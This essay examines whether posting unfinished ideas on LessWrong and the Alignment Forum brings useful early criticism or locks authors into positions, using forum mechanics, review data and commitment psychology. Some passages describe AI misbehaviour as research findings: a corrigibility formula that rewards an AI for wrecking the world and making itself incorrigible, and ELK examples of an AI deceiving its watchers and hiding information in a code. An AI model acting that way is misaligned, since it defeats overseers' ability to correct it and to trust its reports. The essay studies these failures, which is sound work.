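# Publishing half-formed ideas on AI alignment forums: early criticism and the risk of premature commitment

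## What is thinking in public on an alignment forum, and why do people disagree about it?

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intended. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, describes the failure that worries researchers: a machine gets stuck on some proxy for the real goal, and the damage grows as machines become more capable. Much of this research first appears as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, often before the author has finished thinking. Supporters of thinking in public say it exposes mistakes early, while critics say it ties authors to positions they have not yet tested.

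### How the two sites work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. According to *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), by Ruby of the LessWrong team, he seeded the site with daily essays that readers came to call the Sequences, so the site has published writing in instalments from the start. A full post has a title, its own page and a comment thread. A sequence is an ordered set of posts, and any member can create one. Some authors finish a sequence before publishing the first part, while others write each part as they go, so comments on earlier parts can change later ones.

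A quick take is a less formal alternative to a full post. The site called it "shortform" when it became an official feature in 2019. In *Shortform Beta Launch* (2019), Raemon wanted a place for early-stage ideas that an author cannot yet explain well and may not believe are good. Facing a blank post page, Raemon felt expected to write a three-page essay when the idea needed only three paragraphs. Technically, a quick take is a comment on its author's own page, where only that author can start a new entry. Raemon noted that some quick takes later grow into major posts.

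Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. An upvote is supposed to mean "I want to see more of this", not "this is true". Users with more karma cast heavier votes, and posts with more karma stay near the top of the front page longer. In 2022 the team began trying out a separate agree/disagree vote on comments. Quick takes are comments, so readers can upvote one for being interesting and also mark it as wrong. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to send to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, so an unfinished idea can reach many readers within a few days.

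The Alignment Forum is smaller than LessWrong and harder to join. In *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the LessWrong team, which runs both sites, put the membership at about 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited about their work; working on alignment professionally is not enough. Non-members can submit a post and get a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation if it is rejected. While they wait, the post is live on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it and the author can edit it. The software also copies every Alignment Forum post and comment to LessWrong, so what members write for specialists also reaches general readers.

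The team's rule of thumb is that anything a researcher would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab belongs on the Forum. But in the same FAQ, the team also hopes the Forum will become "the archive and library of the field". People tell colleagues things they would not put in a library, and a good part of the disagreement about thinking in public comes from using one website for both informal discussion and an archive.

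### From a mathematicians' forum to a general one

Before 2015, people working on alignment theory talked on LessWrong or, according to *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), in a closed email group on decision theory, the study of rational choice. In March 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum as a public place for these discussions, partly out of embarrassment. *New forum for MIRI research* (2015) explains that academics whom MIRI sent to LessWrong wondered why the site with the decision theory also had posts about polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

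Under the new forum's initial rules, anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise or model mathematically was off-topic. A commenter objected that this might exclude attempts to work towards a formal statement and push people into "cargo cult formalization", or mathematics for show. The person who posted the announcement changed the wording. In this small case, a stranger spotted a flaw in a new text and one edit fixed it, which is the kind of benefit supporters of early posting have in mind.

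By 2018 the site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join, and its subject, the mathematics of idealised agents, was only one of several approaches. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) proposed a wider scope and a "semi-private" setting. The beta opened on 10 July 2018 and the finished Alignment Forum on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Habryka said the new site would replace MIRI's and take over its content. Habryka also announced several introductory sequences, to appear at about one post a day, and asked experienced readers for feedback as the posts came out.

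The founders said at the launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that an online forum now promised much faster and more comprehensive peer review. In the 2021 FAQ, the team listed the features they had in mind as immediate publication, easy linking, and a "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review. Equating the two is generous to the forum, because a vote takes a second and, unlike a referee's report, comes without reasons. Comments do supply reasons, but only when somebody chooses to write them.

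Some people disagreed with the founders' choice. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier proposal on the Forum, rests partly on the complaint that posts there rarely get feedback as deep as a proper review. One commenter, who had a few physics publications, replied that the only useful thing referees had ever done for them was catch a typo in an equation. Another pointed out that journals are often a year or more out of date when they appear. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues (2026) revived the idea in *An Alignment Journal*, which set out plans for a journal on the grounds that forum feedback is fast but "extremely uneven". The journal's editors announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026) that they were inviting the first papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

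### A serial post beside a journal paper

An author can publish a serial post immediately, and can publish the first part before writing the last. Even a fast journal takes longer. *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* (2026) describes about a month from submission to publication as an ambitious goal for the new journal. The wait matters mainly because reviewers use it to examine a complete argument before the public sees it. Readers of a serial post see only a fragment, while the author is still deciding what comes next.

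The reviewers differ too. At a journal, an editor picks them for their expertise, and the new journal expects to pay most of them roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. On a forum, the reviewers are whoever chooses to comment, and they receive karma instead of money. This favours posts on popular subjects by well-known people, but it also allows comments from outsiders no editor would have thought to ask.

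The new journal's editors promise a "definitive, unchanging form of the work", while a forum author can rewrite a post at any time. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, did this with a passage about two agents, Alice and Bob, who merge into one expected-utility maximiser (an agent that ranks options by a single probability-weighted score). Ngo first wrote that the best they could do was to toss a coin over whose interests come first. In reply to a reader's objections, Ngo admitted to having been "a bit lazy" and added that such an agent could not properly choose a coin toss at all, since it never prefers a gamble between two options to both of the options themselves. Ngo then replaced the passage and posted the old and new versions together, but kept the conclusion that this way of merging agents leaves something important out. The edit alone cannot show whether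 the conclusion was sound and only the argument needed repair, or whether Ngo had grown attached to the conclusion.

Readers also hold journal articles and forum posts to different standards, or should. The new journal's editors require that an article's claims be "worthy of belief". They reject without review any essay that sets out a research agenda (a named programme of work with its own vocabulary and planned steps), unless it makes a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A forum post needs only to be worth saying to a colleague, but readers don't always keep that lower standard in mind. Beginners have little reason to treat a sequence of posts as part of a conversation once the site's maintainers have put it on a reading list. The 2021 FAQ recommended four introductory sequences, and a newcomer who found the list late that year reported taking it "quite seriously/literally". The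 newcomer started with the sequence at the top, *Embedded Agency*, and found it a confusing introduction.

### The two claims

The argument for early posting is that it brings early critique, meaning criticism that reaches an author while the idea is still easy to change. An author who posts an unfinished idea will learn of its errors sooner than one who waits, and fixing them will take less work because less has been built on them. A false assumption in part one means rewriting a few paragraphs if a reader catches it that week, but may undo a year's work if nobody catches it until the author has spent that year proving theorems that depend on it.

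Brian Tomasik's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* (2012) argues that people who talk only with those they already know miss comments from strangers, which may be the most useful because they contain ideas the author is least likely to have heard. This supports seeking criticism early, but it is fourth on Tomasik's list of reasons for talking publicly, which runs roughly in order of importance. The first three are that like-minded people may find the discussion through a search engine, that it is easy to link to later, and that it is easy to search. Most of Tomasik's case would apply just as well to a finished essay. Tomasik also acknowledged that readers give up something else to read a weak piece, but still advised less hesitation over new ideas than over new versions of old ones.

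In a 2025 exchange with Wei Dai, a long-time LessWrong contributor who had been urging more careful philosophical reasoning, Ngo credited much of their own productivity to being less careful than other people and willing to put forward ideas that are "half-formed and non-rigorous", iterate, and eventually reach better ones. Ngo rightly called this a "self-narrative", since it is one researcher's account of what works for them, with no record of how they would have done by waiting. Ngo didn't recommend it to everybody, and wrote in the same comment that many academics should be less careful and many people on LessWrong should be more careful.

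Critics argue that publishing an unfinished idea makes lock-in more likely, meaning that the author's beliefs, public statements or research effort stay the same when the evidence warrants a change. On this view, an author who publishes an idea is less likely to give it up than if they had seen the same evidence but kept the idea private. Pointing to a stubborn author doesn't show that posting caused the stubbornness, because people also cling to ideas they have never shown anyone.

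This claim is harder to attribute to one person, and parts of it appear in writing about other subjects. Riedel and colleagues come closest to making it. They want the new journal's review discussions to be confidential because they think public review makes exchanges between authors and reviewers less honest and "more combative and defensive". They are discussing reviews of complete papers, but if they are right, the problem should be at least as bad on a forum, where criticism is public from the first draft onwards.

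The same Tomasik essay that praises public conversation also describes someone who spends months redesigning an organisation, presents the plan, hears about its many flaws, and pushes it through anyway so that the months will not be wasted. The work already done drives the planner, and it would exist even if nothing had been published. The story can also support sharing ideas early, since a planner who had shown a sketch in the first week would have had less to lose.

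### Belief, statement and effort

People who worry about lock-in tend to speak of it as one thing. It is at least three, and they come apart.

Lock-in of belief means that an author privately continues to think an idea is right after the evidence has turned against it. Lock-in of public statement means that the author keeps asserting the idea or doesn't retract earlier statements of it, and lock-in of research effort means that time, money and staff keep going to it. All three require evidence that justifies a change, so an author who holds a position for ten years because it keeps surviving good objections is not locked in.

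An author can change their mind but leave an old statement up simply because they haven't got around to updating it. When readers told the Forum's maintainers that the FAQ's list of introductory sequences was out of date, the maintainers agreed. One of them had been meaning to update it for a while but hadn't done so, and newcomers kept reading the old list. The reverse happens when an author concedes points in the comments out of politeness but remains as convinced as before.

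Researchers can also keep working on an agenda after they stop believing in it. Someone who has hired two people and won a grant to pursue an agenda may find it easiest to carry on until the grant runs out, even if they now privately give it one chance in ten. Another researcher might leave a topic for a better job while still believing the old theory. So a survey that finds authors changing their minds is weak evidence of whether they also changed their projects, and a count of retractions would miss everyone who moved on without saying so.

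### How both claims can be true

An error gets fixed early only if someone notices it and the author then corrects it. Posting in public plausibly makes it more likely that someone will notice the error, because readers can criticize the idea early, but less likely that the author will correct it, because they may already feel committed to the idea.

As an invented example, suppose that an author working privately has a 30% chance of learning about a given error early and an 80% chance of then acting on it. The error gets fixed early 24% of the time. Suppose that posting doubles the chance of learning about the error to 60% but cuts the chance of acting on it to 50%, because the author now has a public position to defend. The error then gets fixed early 30% of the time, so posting is still better. If the chance of acting fell to 35%, the error would get fixed early only 21% of the time, and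 working privately would be better. In general, posting helps with this kind of error as long as the chance of learning about it rises by a larger factor than the chance of acting on it falls.

Whether authors should publish half-formed ideas depends on whether the benefit of having readers catch errors outweighs any stubbornness that publishing causes, so evidence of only one effect can't settle the disagreement. The answer may differ between authors and between posts. A well-known researcher's post on a popular subject may draw dozens of expert comments within days. A newcomer's post on an obscure subject may draw none, in which case the newcomer has taken a public position, with whatever pressure that brings, without getting any criticism in return.

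## How quickly do readers find the errors in early alignment posts?

Somebody has to read an early post closely and write down what is wrong with it before its author can benefit from criticism. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, nearly three years after the Alignment Forum's launch, the LessWrong team counted about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments on the forum, an average of about 4.5 comments per post. The comments include authors' own replies, thanks and requests for clarification, so the average post drew fewer than 4.5 criticisms, and some presumably drew none. Some drafts get more comments than that in a private document before they are posted.

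### More posts, and more of them by machines

LessWrong as a whole has grown a good deal since then. Its first annual review, which covered 2018, considered 1,500 posts, according to *Are we full of bullshit?*, a team member's announcement of the latest review. The figure for 2021 was 4,250, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives 4,826 for 2024.

Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both sites, reported in December 2025 that the number of visitors to LessWrong had also almost doubled that year, but that new content had more than tripled and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. The number of posts that moderators rejected each month jumped in March, which Lightcone blamed on a version of the chatbot GPT-4o that flattered its users. Moderators bear the burden of these submissions first, because they have to look through them for newcomers worth keeping.

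Even the accepted posts are hard to keep up with. There were 748 in November 2025, about 25 a day. According to Lightcone's report, its author reads LessWrong for about two hours a day and still felt that the old list of recent comments missed the interesting ones, so the team built a personalized feed. The author says this feed shows too many old posts and too little current discussion, which is a disadvantage for anyone who has just posted a half-formed idea and wants objections within the week.

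In its first policy on AI writing, dated 24 March 2025, LessWrong barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text and told established users not to post AI text they had barely edited. One user commented that they would want to read even a wholly AI-generated post if it was as good as a human one. Someone replied that this was fine in theory, but that people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either.

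In 2026 LessWrong began requiring authors to put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block. The team also extended automatic rejection to established users, on whom it had enforced the old rules very inconsistently. Its main reason was that a reader who asks why an author is so confident of a claim may learn that a model wrote the sentence and that the author, on rereading it, doesn't believe it. Even sound criticism can't change the author's mind in that case, because the author never held the belief.

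A commenter on the new policy argued that writing something yourself shows you put some work in, but that AI has made text nearly useless as evidence of that work. Readers used to get a rough signal from the prose about which of 25 posts a day to check carefully, and they now get much less of one. Asking authors to disclose their use of AI hasn't worked very well. The EA Forum (2026), a sister site for people interested in effective altruism, first made authors responsible for disclosure. Some people who hadn't used AI added disclosures anyway, and some low-effort generated posts opened with an assurance that the author had edited them substantially. In July 2026 the forum's moderators decided to try automatic labels based on a detection program.

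AI can also review drafts, and LessWrong now publishes instructions for agents that do this for its users. By default, the agent checks whether each claim follows from the premises and whether the cited sources support it. It also looks for an overlooked consideration that an incisive commenter might say makes the entire post wrong. An author who uses these instructions gets at least one close reading of the draft, which some posts with only human commenters have not received.

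### Seventeen months with a minus sign

In June 2024 Max Harms, a MIRI researcher working independently of the institute's own programme, posted a sequence about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, modify it or switch it off. Harms's *CAST* (2024), short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms reasoned that an almost corrigible AI would tend to help its developers fix its remaining flaws, so a near miss might be recoverable. Six instalments followed the introduction within four days. Most were in the format of Harms's private notes, because Harms preferred to have more people see them than to spend time editing them down.

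The mathematical instalment appeared on 9 June. It proposed measuring how much power a human has and having the AI maximise that, though Harms warned that the formula almost certainly failed to capture corrigibility. In simplified form, it reads:

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from the range of values a person might have, and E is the average over all such draws. The function f represents what the AI does. It takes the values the human really holds and the values the human's actions reveal, in that order, and returns a world. The term v(…) is the score that someone with values v would give that world.

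In the first term, a person who really holds v′ acts as if they held v. In the second, the same person acts on v′. Both terms score the resulting world by v, so the difference is how much v gains when the person's actions express it. An AI that ignores the person produces the same world both times and scores zero. Harms included the subtraction so that zero would mean no power.

Harms expected obedience to be the AI's best strategy here. To do well on the first term, the AI should serve the values that the human's actions reveal. It might also try to lower the second term, which counts against it, but there it sees only v′ and can't know which v it would need to work against.

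The mistake is that the AI can compare its two arguments. Suppose it obeys whenever the human's actions don't match their real values, and makes the world terrible by almost anyone's standards whenever they do. In the second term they always match, so the formula subtracts the large negative score of a ruined world, which raises the total. In the first term they match only when v and v′ are the same, and then the two terms cancel.

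Suppose two sets of values, A and B, are equally likely. A world scores 1 under the values it suits and 0 under the other set, but −10 under both if the AI has ruined it.

| v | v′ | AI that always obeys | AI that ruins the world when actions match values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| B | B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| A | B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| B | A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
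| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The destructive AI scores eleven times as much as the obedient one, and it would score even more if it did more damage. If it reduced the world's value to −1,000 instead of −10, its average score would be 500.5. In practice, people mostly act on their values, so this AI would obey in situations that hardly ever arise and be destructive the rest of the time. Harms noted that an easy first step would be to make itself incorrigible.

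Deleting the second term removes this incentive. In the same example, the obedient AI would then average 1 and the destructive one −4.5. But Harms worried that if the human's instructions were ambiguous, this version might serve whatever most people's values have in common, which could mean gathering power until the human clarified them. Another repair kept the minus sign but made the formula more complicated. Harms decided to keep the formalism only as a cautionary tale.

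Harms reported this in *Serious Flaws in CAST*, posted on 19 November 2025, more than seventeen months after the formula. In the original sequence, Harms thanks eight people for early feedback, including Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes, and a ninth, Nathan Helm-Burger, for in-depth collaboration. Harms wrote that none of the researchers who read the work seemed to have noticed the error, that few people had scrutinised the mathematics, and that, as far as Harms knew, no other MIRI researcher had vetted it seriously. Harms found the error while working through a toy problem at the request of a forum user, Towards_Keeperhood.

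Karma is a rough measure of readers' attention. The sequence's page listed the mathematical instalment, which presented the formula, at 26 points, the fewest of the six. The instalment on intuitions about corrigibility had 76. The post admitting that the formula was wrong had 109, about four times as many as the mathematical instalment.

Posting had some effect, since Towards_Keeperhood's request suggests that someone outside Harms's circle of early readers was taking the ideas seriously. Other criticism came from conversation. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, persuaded Harms that the hope of correcting near misses was weaker than the sequence made it seem, because a small improvement in corrigibility might require building an almost entirely new mind. A debate between the two appeared on LessWrong five days before Harms's post. Still, anyone who built on the formula in the meantime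 was using one that contained an incentive to ruin the world. Harms apologised to people the sequence had misled and added warnings to it.

### Three years of natural abstractions

The formula in *CAST* was one equation in one post. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, spread his work on natural abstractions over many posts from about 2020 onwards, which made it harder to check. His central hypothesis is that very different minds, including AI systems, will come to use the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because the world itself favours those summaries. If he is right, it may be much easier to understand what an AI is thinking about and to direct it towards things people care about.

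Some criticism of the natural abstractions agenda came fairly early. Charlie Steiner, for example, suspected there might be too many similar natural abstractions for the idea to help, and Byrnes argued that the agenda missed alignment's most important bottlenecks. Readers can make objections like these without checking the proofs. Nobody published a thorough check of the mathematics until 2023, more than three years after the work began, when Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the whole agenda.

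The three critics first had to reconstruct much of Wentworth's work. He had stated most of his definitions, theorems and proofs informally, and each post added a small piece to earlier ones, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a result. Chan wrote out a proof of one main theorem and Lang a proof of another. The three also met Wentworth and showed him a draft to make sure they were criticising what he actually thought.

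One of the theorems, which Wentworth called the Telephone theorem, describes what information survives as it passes through a long chain of stages, like a message in the children's game. The reviewers pointed out that it only applies in the limit of infinite distance. Someone standing a few feet from a gear may care how fast it is turning, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy. Most concepts people use, like the gear's speed, matter at ordinary distances, which the theorem doesn't cover.

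Another objection was that the definitions depend on how someone describes a system. Suppose two particles are always both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Each particle's position then tells you something about the other's, and Wentworth's definition treats this shared information as an abstraction. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and those two quantities can share no information.

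The reviewers also thought Wentworth had overstated how much was finished. He had written that the core theory was 80% nailed down and called one claim basically proven, though the theorems left out the part at issue. In a 2022 update he mentioned a proof of a further result. He later told the reviewers privately that the proof was wrong and that he put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false. People who had read only the update had no way to know this.

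Soares, who shared Wentworth's hopes for this line of work, had also been trying to review it. He studied it in 2022 and questioned Wentworth throughout a shared trip of about 36 hours, but he never understood the technical details well enough to identify what bothered him, and his review sat in a backlog. He eventually published the review unfinished, saying that Chan, Lang and Jenner's was better.

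Soares did settle one smaller claim. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market will sometimes pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers a market of two people a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. The next deal gives Alice $3 and costs Bob $1, and Bob refuses. Had they taken both deals, each would be $2 better off. Soares replied that two capable reasoners would see this and accept both, or agree in advance to share the proceeds. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, but only after Soares had made the point abstractly several times and then restated it using Alice and Bob.

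When Soares published this example, he got the names in the second deal wrong. A reader pointed this out, then pointed out that the correction was wrong too. The second complaint got a cheerful admission of "just permuting things rather than reading". Public comments work very well for catching this kind of mistake, which any attentive reader can see from the paragraph alone.

Wentworth conceded several of the larger points in the comments. He agreed that the theory needed to cover finite distances and explain how minds encode abstractions, and said he had been working on both. He admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" in one claim, and later that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. He didn't accept that the choice of description was a serious problem, because he thought the arrangement of things in space picks out a preferred description.

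He also defended the loose proofs, explaining that he was trying to get the right pieces quickly and saw little use in polishing mathematics he expected to replace. For the same reason, he didn't think it was important to make mistakes easy to find where he already believed the formal treatment was wrong. This is a sensible way to do research, but it makes early posts less useful for getting criticism, because a reader who finds a hole can't tell whether the author already knows about it.

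People who knew Wentworth could more easily judge how solid his results were. One commenter had asked him about his progress every month or two and had always heard that the mathematics wasn't solid yet, so didn't feel misled. Soares had heard similar caveats but still thought the results were oversold.

About a year and a half after the review, one of its three authors still stood by the criticisms but was less sure that the review had been useful. They had written it partly because many junior researchers seemed too optimistic about the agenda, and by then people were discussing natural abstractions much less. The reviewer guessed at several reasons: Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer mentored in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers; other kinds of research had become more exciting; and some people may have grown pessimistic without saying so.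 When a thorough criticism takes three years to appear, many of the people it was meant for may have stopped following the subject.

### When criticism came quickly

Counterexamples to some ideas have appeared within weeks. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows. Its main example is an AI guarding a diamond. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the AI might know this but report that the diamond is safe, because the people watching would believe so. ARC framed the research as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the AI to answer honestly, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest AI.

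In January 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals, and it had received 197 by the time the contest closed in mid-February. It announced a first batch of winners in late January and the full results in early March. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. None of the proposals solved the problem. ARC sorted many of them into families and published counterexamples. For instance, some entrants wanted to reward the AI for giving answers that a second AI would find useful. ARC objected that the first AI might learn to hide the useful information in a code that only the second AI could read.

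The contest differed from ordinary posting in almost every way that affects how quickly readers find errors. Entrants sent their proposals to ARC, whose researchers had promised to read them and had thought about the problem for longer than nearly all the entrants. Everybody had also agreed beforehand on what would count as a refutation. The quick turnaround is therefore evidence of how quickly committed readers find errors, but only weak evidence of how quickly strangers would.

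A better example of strangers helping comes from the comments on LessWrong's 2026 policy on AI text. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, often dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it up and edits the result. He thought the new rules would force him to label several popular posts as AI output, and linked to four of them. A moderator answered that all four were fine, and that nobody had considered dictation when writing the policy. Nanda pointed out that the wording still seemed to cover it. The policy failed to account for a common way of writing, and the moderators found out because one of their readers happened to write that way.

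### Posting to a deadline

Making researchers post more often might get them more useful criticism. Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried something like this. It set posting days for its five participants, who published about 25 posts between them. Its goal was to produce new researchers with their own promising research agendas, different from the existing ones. None of the five met that goal by Refine's own standard.

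This is very weak evidence about the effect of posting. Refine had no second group that received the same mentoring but kept its drafts private, so nobody can separate the effect of the posting days from that of the selection, the mentoring or the short time available. The target was also demanding, since most people who spend a few months on a hard field don't produce a new agenda. Five people is also a small sample. Even if a programme like this worked for 45% of participants, about one in twenty groups of five would have no successes. And an author can learn of many errors from comments without producing an agenda, which a count of agendas would miss.

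Lightcone's own experiment with deadlines seems to have gone better. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to attend Inkhaven, a residency in Berkeley where they had to publish something every day. They wrote 212 of that month's 748 LessWrong posts, and their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. But people who pay to spend a month writing are probably already better writers, and karma measures whether readers want more of something. Neither programme recorded how many mistakes readers found or how soon, so neither provides evidence about early critique.

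### The annual review as a late check

Each winter, LessWrong members vote on posts from the year before, in a review that began with posts from 2018. The team member who announced the latest round in *Are we full of bullshit?* explained that experiments can settle few of the site's questions, so somebody needs to check whether the posts that excited people still make sense once the novelty has worn off.

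A post needs positive votes from at least two people to get past the first stage. A month for writing reviews follows, and only posts with at least one review go on to the final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, and a vote of strength 9 uses 45. The 50 highest-ranked posts get a permanent spot on the site.

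Members nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024. Only 196, about 4% of the total, received both a review and a positive vote total. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted. In *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, the organisers asked members to add depth by writing up existing public responses to the leading posts and polishing the reviews they had already written.

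The review also works better for finding good posts than bad ones. A commenter on the announcement compared it to a well-known reasoning puzzle in which people test a rule by looking for cases that fit it, when they should look for cases that break it. The commenter wanted an "anti-review" to find posts that readers had loved but that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. A reply suggested comparing the most upvoted posts with the review results. This would identify posts whose reputation had faded, but not what was wrong with them.

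Another commenter noticed that a critic who writes a post's first review helps it reach the final vote, because a post needs a review to qualify. Critics therefore have an incentive to wait until an admirer has reviewed it. They do gain some visibility from reviewing, since the site displays a well-received critical review next to a winning post. For example, Wentworth's objections to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, appear beside one of the previous round's leading posts on the subject.

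Harms's sequence came up for review in the same round, about a year and a half after publication. By then Harms had already published the universe-ruining flaw. One reviewer thought most people still underestimated the sequence's importance and admitted to not having paid much attention to the formalism. Another suspected that the flaw could be fixed and wished someone would try it and check. These reviews give little reason to think the annual review would have found the flaw if Harms had not.

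### What it took to find the errors

In nearly every case here, someone exposed the error by working through a small, concrete example. These included Harms's toy problem, Soares's Alice and Bob, ARC's diamond and thief, and four of Nanda's own posts. Chan, Lang and Jenner needed more formal work, but the gear and the two particles make their objections easy to grasp. How quickly the error was found depended mostly on how soon someone started building an example. Before the first proposal came in, ARC had already arranged for people to build them, while Harms's formula had no worked example until a reader asked for one.

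Posting an idea increases the number of people who might check it for errors, but nobody is responsible for doing so. Checking is slow and rather thankless, and readers tend to skip the parts of a post that need it most, as they seem to have done with Harms's mathematics. Errors in those parts can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. The known delays understate the problem because they include only errors that somebody eventually found.

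## How could publishing an idea fix its author's position?

Critics of early posting think that publishing an idea makes its author less likely to correct the errors readers find. This could happen in four ways. Authors may infer what they believe from what they have said. They may expect a reversal to damage their reputation. Criticism may push them to defend an idea when they should be testing it. And a named research agenda may attract followers and grants that make it hard to abandon.

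### Believing what one has said

LessWrong members were worrying about this within weeks of the site's launch. In *Cached Selves* (2009), Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk argued that people form their self-image partly from memories of what they have said and done. Someone who says something without obvious pressure remembers saying it, concludes that they must believe it, and goes on believing it, even if the original remark was careless or polite. A forum author might suggest an idea as a possibility, defend it in a few comments, and a month later think of themselves as someone who holds that view. Their belief could become locked in this way even without critics or a reputation to protect.

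Salamon and Rayhawk relied on a few well-known psychology experiments. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a tedious task had been interesting. Those who got $20 still thought it was boring, but those who got $1 tended to say later that it had been interesting, perhaps because $1 was too little to explain why they had lied. In another experiment, Freedman and Fraser had a volunteer ask homeowners to put a big, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yards. By Salamon and Rayhawk's account, 19% agreed when they hadn't been asked for anything before, compared with 76% of a group that had agreed to display a three-inch sign two weeks earlier. Nearly half agreed after only signing a petition to keep America beautiful.

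In 2021 one of the two added a note to the post saying that most priming studies had probably failed to replicate. Priming is the supposed effect of incidental cues, such as a word someone has just read, on what they do next. Salamon and Rayhawk had used it as a comparison at the start of the post, and again near the end to argue that people's ordinary thinking must be fairly arbitrary. The failed replications undermine that comparison. They don't affect the bribe and yard sign experiments, which test how people respond to their own past actions, though those experiments have other problems.

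Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the idea behind the $1 bribe in 39 laboratories, with 4,898 recruits. They had most participants write arguments for a policy they opposed, reminding some that they were free to refuse and instructing others to do it. If people infer their beliefs from what they freely choose to say, the first group should have moved further towards the policy. The first group moved 1.00 point on the attitude scale and the second moved 0.97, which isn't a significant difference. A third group wrote a neutral essay and moved only 0.47. So arguing for a position shifted people towards it, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, but how free they felt to refuse made no detectable difference.

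Critics of the replication pointed out that even the people who were given instructions had felt moderately free to refuse, so perhaps both groups had drawn conclusions from their own behaviour. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom in the same condition and still counted their results as support for the theory. They agreed that they had tested one procedure and had not disproved the theory. Most of the earlier experiments they listed had fewer than 25 people in each condition, while theirs had more than 1,000.

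The yard-sign result hasn't replicated well either. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. Making a small request first worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Other experiments with the technique find a small effect on average, and none has matched the size of the original. Dolinski (2009) also found results that seriously challenged the explanation that people agree because they have come to see themselves differently.

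The claim in *Cached Selves* survives only in a much weaker form: writing arguments for an idea probably moves the writer a little towards it. Some of that shift may be reasonable, since people sometimes discover good arguments by writing. The shift would presumably also happen if they wrote in a private notebook, so there is little reason to blame publication for it.

### The remedies in *Cached Selves*

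Salamon and Rayhawk listed five groups of possible remedies but said they weren't recommending them. The first is to reduce the pressure on what one says, for example by avoiding petitions, having tenure or independent wealth, or writing anonymously. It also includes leaving "social lines of retreat" by avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to take back and telling people in advance that one often changes one's mind.

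Another approach is for people to say only things they wouldn't mind staying consistent with, either by being scrupulously honest or by talking like the person they hope to become. People can also change what they count as consistent. Someone just persuaded of a view can think of themselves as a person who changes their mind after good conversations, rather than as a supporter of that view. They can treat their past as inherited from a stranger, and anything they said for a small reward as if they had said it at gunpoint.

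The remaining suggestions are to list the strongest pressures on one's beliefs and compensate for them, perhaps by writing critiques of one's own views, and to build better habits of thought. These habits include giving an equally capable friend's opinion as much weight as one's own from ten minutes ago, and going back to the raw evidence instead of relying on an old conclusion about it. A commenter proposed "thought quarantine", in which people observe and test a new idea for a while before adopting it.

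Some of these remedies conflict with the reason for posting early. Vague claims are easier to retreat from, but readers can't find the errors in them. Harms's formula was at least definite enough for a toy problem to expose its error. Telling readers to expect changes of mind seems better, because the claim can stay definite. The 2021 note's author still used many of the strategies and found them helpful, but asked readers not to believe in them because of the studies.

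### The price of a reversal

Reputation can keep an author's public position in place after they have stopped believing it. Readers come to associate the author with the idea, so if the evidence turns against it, a public retraction might lower their opinion of the author's judgement. Saying nothing carries little risk unless somebody asks, so the safest response is often to stop mentioning the idea. This initially locks in only the author's public position, but an author who keeps defending the idea to save face may eventually be persuaded by their own defence.

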